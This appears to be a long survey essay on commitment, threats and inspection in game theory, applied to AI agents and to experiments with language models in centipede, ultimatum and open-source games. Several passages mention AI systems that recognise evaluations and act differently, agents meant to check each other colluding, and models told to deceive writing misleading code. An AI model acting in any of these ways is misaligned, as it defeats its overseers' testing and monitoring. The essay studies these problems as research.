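An agent could try to avoid the race with a conditional policy, such as accepting reasonable demands and punishing unreasonable ones. This works in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players can agree to aim for mutual cooperation. It works less well when they want different outcomes. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies. One thinks that asking for more than the Nash bargaining solution is bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. These two mathematical rules for dividing the gains from an agreement can give different answers. When the systems meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

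A gentler policy is to accept unfair offers some of the time. In the ultimatum game with 100 points, suppose the responder considers an even split fair, and the proposer offers 30 and keeps 70. By backward induction, the responder should accept, because 30 is better than nothing. But if the proposer knows that the responder will accept anything, it will offer almost nothing. If the responder instead accepts with probability *q*, the proposer expects 70*q*, which is less than the 50 it would get from a fair offer when *q* is below 5/7, or about 71%. With *q* = 0.7, for example, the proposer expects 49 and the responder 21.

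In general, the responder accepts an offer of *x* below 50 with a probability slightly under 50/(100 − *x*). This gives the proposer no reason to make an unfair offer, but loses fewer deals than always refusing unfair offers. Suppose the proposer honestly believes it deserves 60 and offers 40. The responder still accepts with a probability just under 5/6, or about 83%.

The entrant can use the same method against an incumbent that is committed to fighting. If it enters with probability *p*, the incumbent's expected payoff is 2 − 3*p*. When *p* is above 1/3, this is less than the 1 the incumbent would get from sharing, so entering just over a third of the time removes its reason to commit. If the incumbent commits anyway, the entrant loses about a third of a point on average, instead of the whole point it would lose by always entering.

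These refusals are themselves threats that fail Selten's test. When the random draw comes out as "refuse", the responder must turn down 30 points and gains nothing by doing so, so the threat works only if the proposer knows in advance that the responder will refuse. Randomising reduces the responder's expected loss from a failed threat, but the responder still needs a reason to refuse when the draw requires it.

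DiGiovanni discusses the general policy of making a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that it solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents will adopt it, or if the other agent will choose its best response to it. The first assumption is doubtful because agents can accept the same decision theory and still model a situation differently, or have learned to bargain against different opponents. The second is doubtful because an agent that adopts the policy is itself refusing to adapt to the other's demands, so it can't be confident that the other won't refuse as well. The other may reason that most agents yield to demands that are truly unconditional, and so demand more.

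Yudkowsky has also proposed that two agents who disagree about fairness should make a series of concessions. Each starts with the outcome it considers fair, say 100 for both. It then offers outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other, then 96 and 98, until the two agents' offers meet. Neither agent gains by starting with a greedier idea of fairness, and the two avoid outright conflict.

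DiGiovanni objects that an agent may prefer not to take part. He imagines an AI, Clippy, that would not much mind a fight and expects another AI, Friendly, to back down. If Clippy agreed to the procedure, Friendly would know that the worst conflict was no longer possible and might demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy takes part. But to trust that promise, Clippy would have to verify, before either of them commits, what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused.

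DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because fair demands are less risky when more opponents will accept them. But updatelessness does not remove the incentive to commit early. It can save an agent from a commitment that it would have rejected after a little more thought, but it doesn't help if the commitment was a good bet given the agent's beliefs about its opponent and the opponent turned out to be equally stubborn.

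## When inspection is partial, noisy or out of date

Most arguments for transparent commitment assume that the entrant reads the incumbent's program correctly and at no cost, and that the program doesn't change afterwards. Real inspection rarely meets these conditions, and even a small flaw can remove the whole advantage of committing first, at least in equilibria where nobody randomises.

### Seeing the leader's move with a slight error

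Models of commitment usually assume both that one player moves first and that the other sees that move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, separated these assumptions and found that the first mover's advantage disappears if the follower sees the move with even a slight error.

*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example by computer. In the example, a leader and a follower each choose S or C. The leader's payoff is listed first.

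| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays S** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader plays C** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower move simultaneously, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so both play C and each gets 4. If the follower sees the leader's move first, it does best to copy it. The leader then gets 5 from S and 4 from C, so it commits to S.

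Suppose the follower sees a report of the leader's move that is wrong once in 100 times. The leader can then no longer play S for certain in equilibrium. If it did, the follower would treat any report of C as a mistake and play S regardless of the report, so the leader could raise its payoff from 5 to 6 by switching to C. If the leader plays C for certain, the follower dismisses any report of S and plays C, and the leader has no reason to switch. So the only equilibrium without randomising is the one the players would reach if they moved simultaneously. The same argument works if the report is wrong once in a million times.

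Noise also stops subgame perfection from excluding any Nash equilibria, because the follower never knows which of two nodes it is at, and so neither node begins a subgame. The follower doesn't need a belief revision policy. An unexpected report always had a positive probability of being a misreading, so Bayes' rule applies.

In the entry game, the entrant acts on what it expects the incumbent's program to do, even if it seems to read the opposite. It stays out if it expects a fight and enters if it expects sharing, so both of the original equilibria survive. An incumbent that published its program first could be sure of getting 2 with perfect inspection, but with imperfect inspection it gets 2 only if the entrant already expected it to fight.

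### The reply with mixed strategies

Van Damme and Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomise. They showed that his game always has such an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small.

With 1% noise, the leader plays S with probability 0.99 and C with probability 0.01. A report of C is equally likely to be true (0.01 × 0.99) or false (0.99 × 0.01), so the follower is indifferent between its moves. It plays S with probability 0.49 after a report of C, and always plays S after a report of S. The leader gets about 4.99 from either move, almost as much as with perfect observation.

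Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give general formulas for a similar game, which also fit Bagwell's payoffs. If the report is wrong with probability *ε*, the leader plays S with probability 1 − *ε*, and the follower answers a report of C with S with probability

(1 − 4*ε*) / (2 − 4*ε*).

This falls to zero when *ε* is one quarter. Turocy likewise finds that the equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time. In a third equilibrium, the leader plays S with probability only *ε*.

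Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend the reply to games with many players. Except when payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise.

Huck and Müller also ran the game with students. With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders played S in the fifth and last round, which supports van Damme and Hurkens.

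The leader has to break its own commitment occasionally because the follower has a reason to heed the report only if C is a real possibility. Execution errors can also make C possible. Suppose a leader's program always selects S but its move comes out as C 2% of the time, while the follower misreads 1% of moves. A report of C is then about twice as likely to be true as false, so the follower should act on it. The leader again benefits from committing to S, without deliberately randomising, so occasional malfunctions can make an agent's commitment more effective.

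### Paying to look

Inspection may be accurate but costly. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's move has even a small cost, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. A follower that is sure what it will find has no reason to pay to look. Mixed strategies can help here too. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower can buy a more or less precise signal of the leader's move.

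Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study what happens when one player can pay to simulate the other and learn its exact move. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, she loses everything and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, she declines and neither gains anything.

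Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the AI. In one equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates it with probability 5/6 and trusts it blindly otherwise. She is indifferent between simulating and trusting, because simulating costs $7,000 and gives her a 7% chance of saving $100,000. Bobble is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, because cooperating earns $25,000 for certain and defecting earns $150,000 with probability 1/6. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If the simulation cost only $1,000, the AI would defect 1% of the time, but Alice would simulate as often as before, because her probability of simulating has to keep Bobble indifferent.

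Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version for games where both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the player who can be simulated could commit to a move. If simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, it adds an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away remains, so simulation makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it.

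We can apply the same method to the entry game. Suppose reading the incumbent's program lowers the entrant's payoff by *c*, which is less than one half. If the entrant always read it, the incumbent would always fight, so the entrant would lose *c* to learn what it already knew. Both original equilibria survive, since in each the entrant already knows what it would find. In a new third equilibrium, the incumbent fights with probability *c*, and the entrant reads the program with probability 2/3 and otherwise enters without reading it. The incumbent gets 1 on average, no more than it would get by sharing, and the entrant gets 1 − 2*c*.

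### When simulation makes things worse

Simulation can harm both players. Kovařík and colleagues imagine two people who could start a business together and earn 100 each. One protects the money with a four-letter password. The other could steal it by guessing the password, but a wrong guess leads to jail. Without simulation, they work together and nobody guesses. If simulation is cheap, the second person can learn the password by simulating the first, who foresees the theft and refuses to start the business.

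Simulation can also harm only the simulator. In another of their examples, the simulator gets 2 in the original game. Free simulation adds an equilibrium in which the simulator gets 1, because the other player can now profitably commit to a move it would otherwise never make. An entrant has the same problem if it can read a program that commits the incumbent to fight.

These results assume that the simulator always makes its best response to what it finds. Kovařík and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out non-credible threats by the simulator and limits how widely the results apply. So in their model the simulator must pass the standard credibility test, but the simulated player does not, because it has in effect already committed.

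They also assume that simulation reveals the result of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and lets the simulator learn only the probabilities. In its version of the trust game, Alice gains 20 from cooperation and loses 100 from defection. If she simulates a robot that always cooperates, she will trust it. But she will also trust one that cooperates 99% of the time, so the robot's owner has a reason to submit that one instead. The owner has the same reason to keep lowering the probability until it reaches 100/120, or about 83%, where Alice expects to gain nothing from trusting the robot. She then can't recover the cost of simulation, so she doesn't simulate, and the outcome is again no trust.

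Simulation helps again if Alice has a good alternative. Suppose she can trust the robot partially, gaining 10 if it cooperates and losing 25 if it defects. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, she switches to partial trust, which is worse for its owner. The owner therefore has it cooperate about 88% of the time, and Alice's expected gain is large enough to justify a simulation that uses few resources. Unpredictable randomness can also protect cooperation that depends on privacy. For example, if the business partner's password is random, simulation reveals only that every password is equally likely.

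However, this kind of simulation cannot help in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. This includes the entry game, where the incumbent responds to entry.

### Programs that know only part of each other

In these models, only one player inspects the other. Duclaux and colleagues also developed a model of mutual but partial transparency. Instead of the other program's source code, each program receives a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the programs the other player could have submitted. A "transparency map" determines which belief each possible program produces. Transparency is full if the belief always gives the true program probability 1, and absent if every program produces the same belief.

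Partial information is useless if it reveals nothing about behaviour. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program it might submit, any belief that program might receive and any move, it could submit another program that looks the same to the opponent but makes that move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the equilibrium outcomes without randomising are the same in the program game as in the original game. The opponent's program can respond only to the information it receives, so a player can switch to its best reply without changing the opponent's move. In equilibrium, each player must therefore already be making its best reply.

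Black-box testing observes a program's responses without reading its code, so it can miss a program that behaves well on every test and differently on every other input. If the incumbent can recognise tests, the entrant has to judge the incumbent by its incentives, as in Selten's test. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the problem of AI systems that can tell when they are being evaluated.

They also measured the effect of partial information in a prisoner's dilemma with eight programs. A program cooperates if it assigns at least a certain probability, called its caution, to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate. They varied the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the map removes, from 0 to 1. Some maps made it hard to distinguish programs that behaved alike, and others made it hard to distinguish programs with similar code.

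| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation, with maps based on behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

With a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium leads to mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reaches it. With maps based on code and a caution of 0.5, the threshold is only 0.07. These thresholds partly depend on a convention for pairs of programs whose behaviour nobody has been able to determine. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no single threshold.

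So cooperation can survive quite poor inspection, unless programs require certainty. But punishing doesn't lower the punisher's payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, so the experiments do not show how much transparency would sustain a threat that hurts whoever carries it out, such as a threat to fight entry. Duclaux and colleagues use cooperation to represent collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check one another, so they suggest that designers control what such agents can learn about each other, and do not recommend more transparency.

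An agent may have access to another agent's program without understanding it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the parameters of neural networks as incomprehensible to other agents, and proposes that agents write their policies as source code, which language models can interpret approximately. An AI's written reasoning may not help, because it doesn't necessarily show the computation that determines what the AI does.

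### Programs that change after inspection

A commitment is harder to communicate when inspection is noisy, and it can be reversed if the AI's code is rewritten. Kovařík and colleagues list fake source code and later changes to genuine code among the limitations of simulation.

The outcome depends on when the incumbent can rewrite its program. If it can do so only until the entrant moves, the entrant's information may be out of date, but the incumbent must choose its final program without knowing whether the entrant will enter. The firms are in effect choosing simultaneously, so both of the original equilibria are possible.

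If the incumbent can rewrite its program after entry, it again has a decision node then, so its threat fails the standard subgame-perfection test no matter how accurately the entrant read the original program.

The incumbent's program can deter entry even if it can be rewritten. If rewriting would reduce the incumbent's payoff by more than the 2 it would gain by sharing, it will fight. If rewriting doesn't reduce its payoff but works only with probability *r*, the entrant expects *r* − (1 − *r*) = 2*r* − 1 from entering, so it stays out if *r* is below one half. An entrant should therefore investigate what the program contains, who can change it, how quickly, and how much changing it would reduce the incumbent's payoff.

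An agent might also lock only part of its program, such as a component that caps its price, and leave the exact price open. *The Limits of Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier) studies leaders who can commit to a range of actions but not to a particular one. If the available ranges cover all the leader's options without overlapping, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get with full commitment and with none. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) examines a related case where an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's actions but not others.

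### Delays in verification

Even an irreversible program takes time to verify. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes in its research agenda two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If neither can immediately verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and discover too late that the demands add up to 120%. This is a form of the commitment race, and it can happen even if the eventual verification is perfect.

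Two AIs can avoid getting stuck with incompatible demands if each can revoke its own on discovering the conflict. But an AI that can revoke its demand has a later decision to make, and the standard test predicts that it will then give way. If the other AI knows this, it has reason to demand more. Each may therefore prefer an irrevocable demand, even though both could then be stuck with incompatible ones.

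The group's preferred remedy is to make conflict less harmful while the AIs keep bargaining as if it were as harmful as before. For example, they could agree in advance to replace the worst form of conflict with a milder one if their demands clash, even if they disagree about what division would be fair. However, an AI that expects milder conflict might demand more, so the others may refuse to take part unless they can rule that out.

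### Private information

A program's response may depend on facts that its code does not contain. Suppose the incumbent's program fights if the firm has enough cash to survive a price war and shares the market if it doesn't. The entrant can read this rule and verify that it will run, but still has to estimate the incumbent's cash.

The incumbent could disclose the missing fact, but disclosure can be dangerous. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which country 1 proposes a division of some territory and country 2 accepts or goes to war. Country 1 thinks country 2's army is probably weak, so it makes an offer that a strong country 2 would reject. A strong country 2 could avoid war by letting inspectors see its army. But the inspectors would also discover where its defences are weakest, and country 1 could then attack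 there. Country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries go to war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a program that discloses information conditionally. Country 2 reveals its strength only if country 1's program will accept the agreed division and not exploit the information. If a player submits some other program, the rest share information with each other to punish that player, but reveal nothing to it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these programs can support any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could get while the others punish it. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse.

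They also construct programs that do this by simulating one another. These adapt Oesterheld's program, which cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. The programs form only an approximate equilibrium. With *ε* = 0.01, a player can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by deviating.

Agents must still prove that the code they share is the code that runs. A new obstacle is that sharing the code may reveal private information before the other side has committed to anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules. Alternatively, the agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both programs agree to disclose. The entrant would then have to trust the box instead of the incumbent.

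### Players with limited computing power

Subgame perfection requires players to make the best move at every node, but at some nodes no realistic computer can find that move. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, illustrate this with a game that uses a one-way permutation, a function *f* that rearranges a set of messages and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Player 1 secretly picks a message *x* and sends *f*(*x*) to player 2, who wins by replying with *x*. A player 2 with unlimited computing power always wins, but a realistic one can do little better than guess.

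It is too strong to require player 2's program to do at least as well as any other efficient program after every possible message. For each message, there is a short program that contains the right answer, and no single efficient program can match all of these.

Requiring only that the program does well after most messages is too weak. Gradwohl and colleagues change the game so that both players get 2 if both send the message 0, and both lose 2 if only one of them does. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser loses 1. Suppose both players choose at random among the other messages, and player 2 plans not to answer 0 with 0. This plan passes the weaker test because player 1 never sends 0. But the plan is an empty threat, because if player 1 did send 0, player 2 would prefer to answer with 0. Player 1 should therefore send 0 and get 2.

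Gradwohl and colleagues instead propose threat-free Nash equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces an empty threat. A player faces an empty threat if they could gain by deviating at some point, provided that play from then on is itself free of empty threats. Like backward induction, the definition starts from the end of the game, but it allows a bad off-path plan if correcting the plan would not tempt anyone to deviate.

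In the entry game, threat-free equilibrium rules out the plan to fight, because the entrant would gain by entering if the incumbent then shared. But suppose the entrant would lose 0.5 by entering even if the incumbent shared. The entrant should then stay out whatever the incumbent plans, so the plan to fight does not affect its decision. Subgame perfection still rules out this plan, but threat-free equilibrium allows it.

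To apply the idea to players with limited computing power, Gradwohl and colleagues restrict the game to strategies that efficient programs can carry out and that break the cryptography with at most a small probability. They assume each player chooses a program before the game and cannot change it later. They consider it meaningless to ask for the best move at a single node, because the computational limit applies to the program as a whole. An agent that could replace its program after seeing each message could escape the limit by finding the right replacement, but that may be as hard as solving the original problem.

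## How people and language models play these games

The credibility test concerns what player 2 would do if player 1 went in, which nobody observes when player 1 stays out. Most experiments record only where play stops, so much of each player's plan remains unknown.

### Centipede games with people

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had pairs of people play a game in which each player in turn either takes the larger share of a growing pile of money or passes. Play did not follow the standard prediction that the first player takes at once. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, list many later experiments that found the same result with longer games, other payoffs, more players and different groups of people. In one replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*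 (2015), play moved towards immediate taking somewhat faster than in the original.

EconPort, an economics teaching website, gives two explanations for passing. Selfish players may imitate altruists, much as in the reputation models of 1982, and some people experiment or press the wrong key.

Chess players are an obvious group to test because they practise looking ahead. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2009 that chess players usually stopped at once, but Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found that they passed much as other people do. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, objects that both studies assumed common knowledge of rationality among chess players, which no experiment can verify. Player 1 may stop at once because they think player 2 would probably stop next, without any view about what player 2 believes. Player 1 may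 pass because they doubt player 2's rationality, or because they care about the total payoff, in which case the sums of money are not the real payoffs.

Wang therefore asked players what they believed. The experiment had 120 students, half of whom played this three-move game:

| How the game ends | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays out | 20 | 10 |
| Player 1 goes in, player 2 stops | 10 | 40 |
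| Player 1 goes in, player 2 continues, player 1 stops | 40 | 30 |
| Player 1 goes in, both continue | 25 | 45 |

The other half played a version in which the total was always 50. Everyone played 15 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the students chose their moves in advance and then predicted their partner's moves. Player 2 also estimated player 1's prediction, then estimated it again after learning that player 1 had gone in. Wang paid the students for accurate predictions.

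Most students did what was best for them given their stated beliefs, at a rate below 100% but not significantly below 80%. They were less sure that other students would do the same. There was no common belief in rationality even at the start, and belief in rationality was rarer still after player 1 went in. Strong belief in rationality requires player 2 to be certain at that point that player 1 hoped player 2 would continue and planned to stop at the last node, and few students were certain of this. A student who put the chance at 95% would fail this strict standard, but the result suggests that people do not automatically look for a rational explanation of a surprising move.

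To learn about off-path moves, experimenters often ask people to state their choices in advance. Hu and colleagues used six centipede games to test whether this changes how people play. People stopped later than in ordinary play when they only had to say in advance where they would stop. When they had to state a move for every node, the difference was not significant in five of the six games. Asking about every node therefore seems a reasonable way to study untested threats.

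### Do language models compute backward induction?

Experiments with language models raise the separate questions of whether a model can work out the backward-induction solution, whether it acts on that solution, and whether it plays differently after reading its opponent's strategy. None of the studies below tested the strongest public models as of December 2026, which are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

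Saponara, Abels and colleagues (October 2026) gave eight models a six-node centipede game in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. The newest OpenAI model among them was GPT-5.4, and the others included open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. Whoever takes gets three quarters of the pot, and the other player gets the rest. If player 2 passes at the last node, both players get nothing in one version and half the pot each in the other. Under backward induction, players should take at every node in both versions.

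The researchers asked about each node separately and told the model how play had reached it. At node 3, for example, they told player 1 that it had passed at node 1, even if it would have taken there. The answers therefore include off-path moves, which ordinary play doesn't show.

Three models, GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, almost always took at most of the nodes. This looks like backward induction, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B passed a comprehension test about the game less than 23% of the time, while most of the other models passed it more than 97% of the time. Even a model that understands the game could take at every node by following a simpler rule, such as "take if the other player could leave me with less next turn". Both this rule and backward induction lead to taking at every node of the centipede game, so play in that game can't show which one a model is using. Play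 in Ann and Bob's game could, because Ann would stop at node 1 under the simpler rule but continue under backward induction.

GPT-5.4 took with certainty only from node 3 onwards. If player 2 could predict this, it should take 60 at node 2, because passing would leave it with 30. If player 1 foresaw that, it should take 30 at node 1, because passing would leave it with 20. So GPT-5.4's later moves fit backward induction, but it did not reliably make the earlier moves that backward induction also requires.

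Saponara and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This probably made the models look less capable than they are. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) compared three pairs of models, each pair with one reasoning and one non-reasoning version. The reasoning versions did better in centipede games and in number-guessing games, which also reward thinking several steps ahead.

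That comparison was part of a much larger study, published in April 2026, of 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The newest models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The centipede games, which had six and ten nodes, contribute to a combined score for strategic depth, which ranges from 0.54 to 0.90. Since this score also covers the guessing games, it doesn't show how often each model ended the centipede game at the first node.

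### Do they follow it?

The repeated games in the same study give clearer evidence of what models do when they know a game is about to end. The models knew in advance that they would play ten rounds. The table shows how often some of them cooperated.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
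| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

These figures combine several games, mostly prisoner's dilemmas and similar games about contributing to a common fund. The larger models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so their figures are less precise. For comparison, Affonso reports that people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma.

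In the last round of a prisoner's dilemma, a player can see that defection gives a higher payoff by making one comparison, without backward induction. Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore cooperate because it gives weight to the other player's payoff or to fairness, which its written reasoning mentions even in round 10. If so, it is playing a game with different payoffs, and its cooperation does not contradict subgame perfection. Affonso acknowledges that the model may instead not be inclined to apply backward induction to such decisions.

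Gemini 3 Pro defected every time in the last round but often cooperated before that. Under backward induction, it would have defected from round 1. However, the larger models played against fixed strategies, including tit-for-tat. The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and then defect. In the standard prisoner's dilemma that Affonso used, this earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. A model that expects its opponent to reciprocate can rationally depart from backward induction, as Pettit and Sugden argued about people.

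GPT-5 Nano played as backward induction predicts, but it may not have been reasoning about the end of the game. It cooperated only 2.1% of the time after its opponent cooperated, and hardly changed its play from one round to the next.

In the ultimatum game, backward induction predicts an offer of almost nothing. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 of the 100 tokens, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. A model may make a large offer because it expects the responder to refuse a small one, which would mean treating a threat that fails Selten's test as credible. It may also prefer an even split. Responses to low offers would be better evidence, because a responder that turns down 10 tokens is carrying out such a threat.

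Models also punish defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected. But punishing does not lower the punisher's payoff in a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, so this does not show that the model would carry out a threat that left it worse off.

### The same payoffs, different moves

In the centipede game that ends in an even split, GPT-5.1 passed at every node, including the last, where player 2 could have taken three quarters of the pot. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, chose to take at every node from node 3 onwards. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3 in Google's Flash models.

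These changes limit what an entrant can learn from watching "agents like" the incumbent. An entrant that has seen several versions of a model share the market may be wrong to expect the same from the next one. The changes also make these results an unreliable forecast for the models of December 2026.

Instructions also affect how models play. Saponara and colleagues gave the models the answers that human participants had chosen in a test of social value orientation, the weight someone gives to other people's payoffs relative to their own, and told the models to act accordingly. The more generous the person, the less likely the model was to take, except at the last node of the version where passing left both players with nothing. There, even generous players have good reason to take. With these instructions, the models' choices also came closer to those of the human sample, and the average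 error fell by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and by 36% in the one that ends with an even split.

The monetary payoffs were the same throughout, so an opponent that wants to apply backward induction to a language model needs to know what the model's instructions make it value. It cannot learn this from the game tree or from the model's parameters alone. Asking the model might not help either. When the models took the test of social value orientation without any such instructions, their results did not predict how they played the centipede game. GPT-5.4 scored as selfish when it answered for itself and as generous when it predicted a participant's answers.

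### Can models read an opponent's program?

Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received one another's source code before playing a prisoner's dilemma. Analysing the code worked so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random.

Language models are better at this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, did best, answering correctly 88.0% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84.2% of the time with all the names in the code replaced by meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes about programs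 that randomise.

This test reveals little about whether models can recognise threats, because it covers only what a program does when nobody defects. One program might cooperate unconditionally, and another might cooperate until its opponent defects, then defect forever. The correct answer is "yes" for both, although only the second contains a threat. To test for this ability, researchers would have to ask models what each program does after a defection.

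### What models do when strategies are visible

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write programs to play against each other. All the players were copies of Kimi-K2, an open model from 2025 that its developer has since replaced with much stronger versions. In each of ten stages, both players submitted a Python program, and the two programs played ten rounds. Each program received the other's current code as input. Before writing a new program, each player could also study the one its opponent had used in the previous stage.

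The researchers told some players only to maximise their own score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive their opponent where that would help. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the resulting programs. Cooperative players mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's approach. Deceptive players tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only group that often submitted programs meant to mislead, but they did not score much better than the players they faced. Because the deceptive players' instructions suggested misleading the opponent through the code, the experiment does not show whether models would do this unprompted.

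Verifying which program will run does not protect an entrant against code that its author wrote to be misunderstood.

The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and came to resemble tit-for-tat, which does not require reading code. The models still responded to their opponents. After the first stage, GPT-4o classified only 9.9% of their strategic choices as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

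It is hard to say how much of the cooperation came from transparency, because the players met repeatedly and could replace their programs after every stage. Each therefore had an ordinary reason to keep the other's goodwill, which players in a one-shot program game don't have. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle on cooperation.

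### Strategies in plain language

Glass is played once, and its strategies are short texts instead of programs. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. The dictator's text can make this choice depend on the recipient's text. In the August 2026 tournament, Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

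Each player's utility from *v* units is ln(1 + *v*), so each additional unit adds less than the one before. A dictator gets ln 61 ≈ 4.11 by taking and ln 31 ≈ 3.43 by sharing. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's utility by about 0.68 and gives the recipient 3.43.

Mirror, which shares with a recipient only if the recipient would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. The dictator moves last and always gains by taking, so by the standard test its threat to take from selfish players is credible but its promise to share is not. Mirror won because the other texts could respond to that promise before the dictator acted.

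When Mirror meets a copy of itself, its rule is consistent with both sharing and with both taking. Claude Opus 4.6 chose sharing. GPT-5.6 Sol, applying the same texts, agreed with Opus's decisions in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 agreed in 78. Despite this agreement, a player who relies on a written strategy still needs to know how the model that carries it out will resolve such ambiguities.

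Well-meaning strategies could also clash. Cooperation coalition takes from players who share with everyone, because their generosity rewards selfish players. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat someone who always shares. The two strategies therefore take from each other, although both punish selfishness and would share with Mirror. Full transparency leads to conflict here because each player can see that the other breaks its rules.

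The models in this tournament applied strategies they had been given, so the results do not show whether reading the other player's strategy would change a model's choice. Glass suspects that it would. In CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark, models with stronger reasoning defected more readily in one-shot games. Glass suggests that these models might cooperate conditionally if they could read the other player's policy.

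None of these four studies compares the same model's choices with and without access to its opponent's strategy. Researchers could do this with the entry game by asking a model whether it enters, first showing it only the payoffs and then also showing it an incumbent's program that fights. If the model enters the first time and stays out the second, the program's content has deterred it. Researchers could also have a model play the incumbent, tell it to threaten a fight, and have the entrant enter anyway. They could then see whether the model fights and gets −1 when it could get 1 by not fighting.
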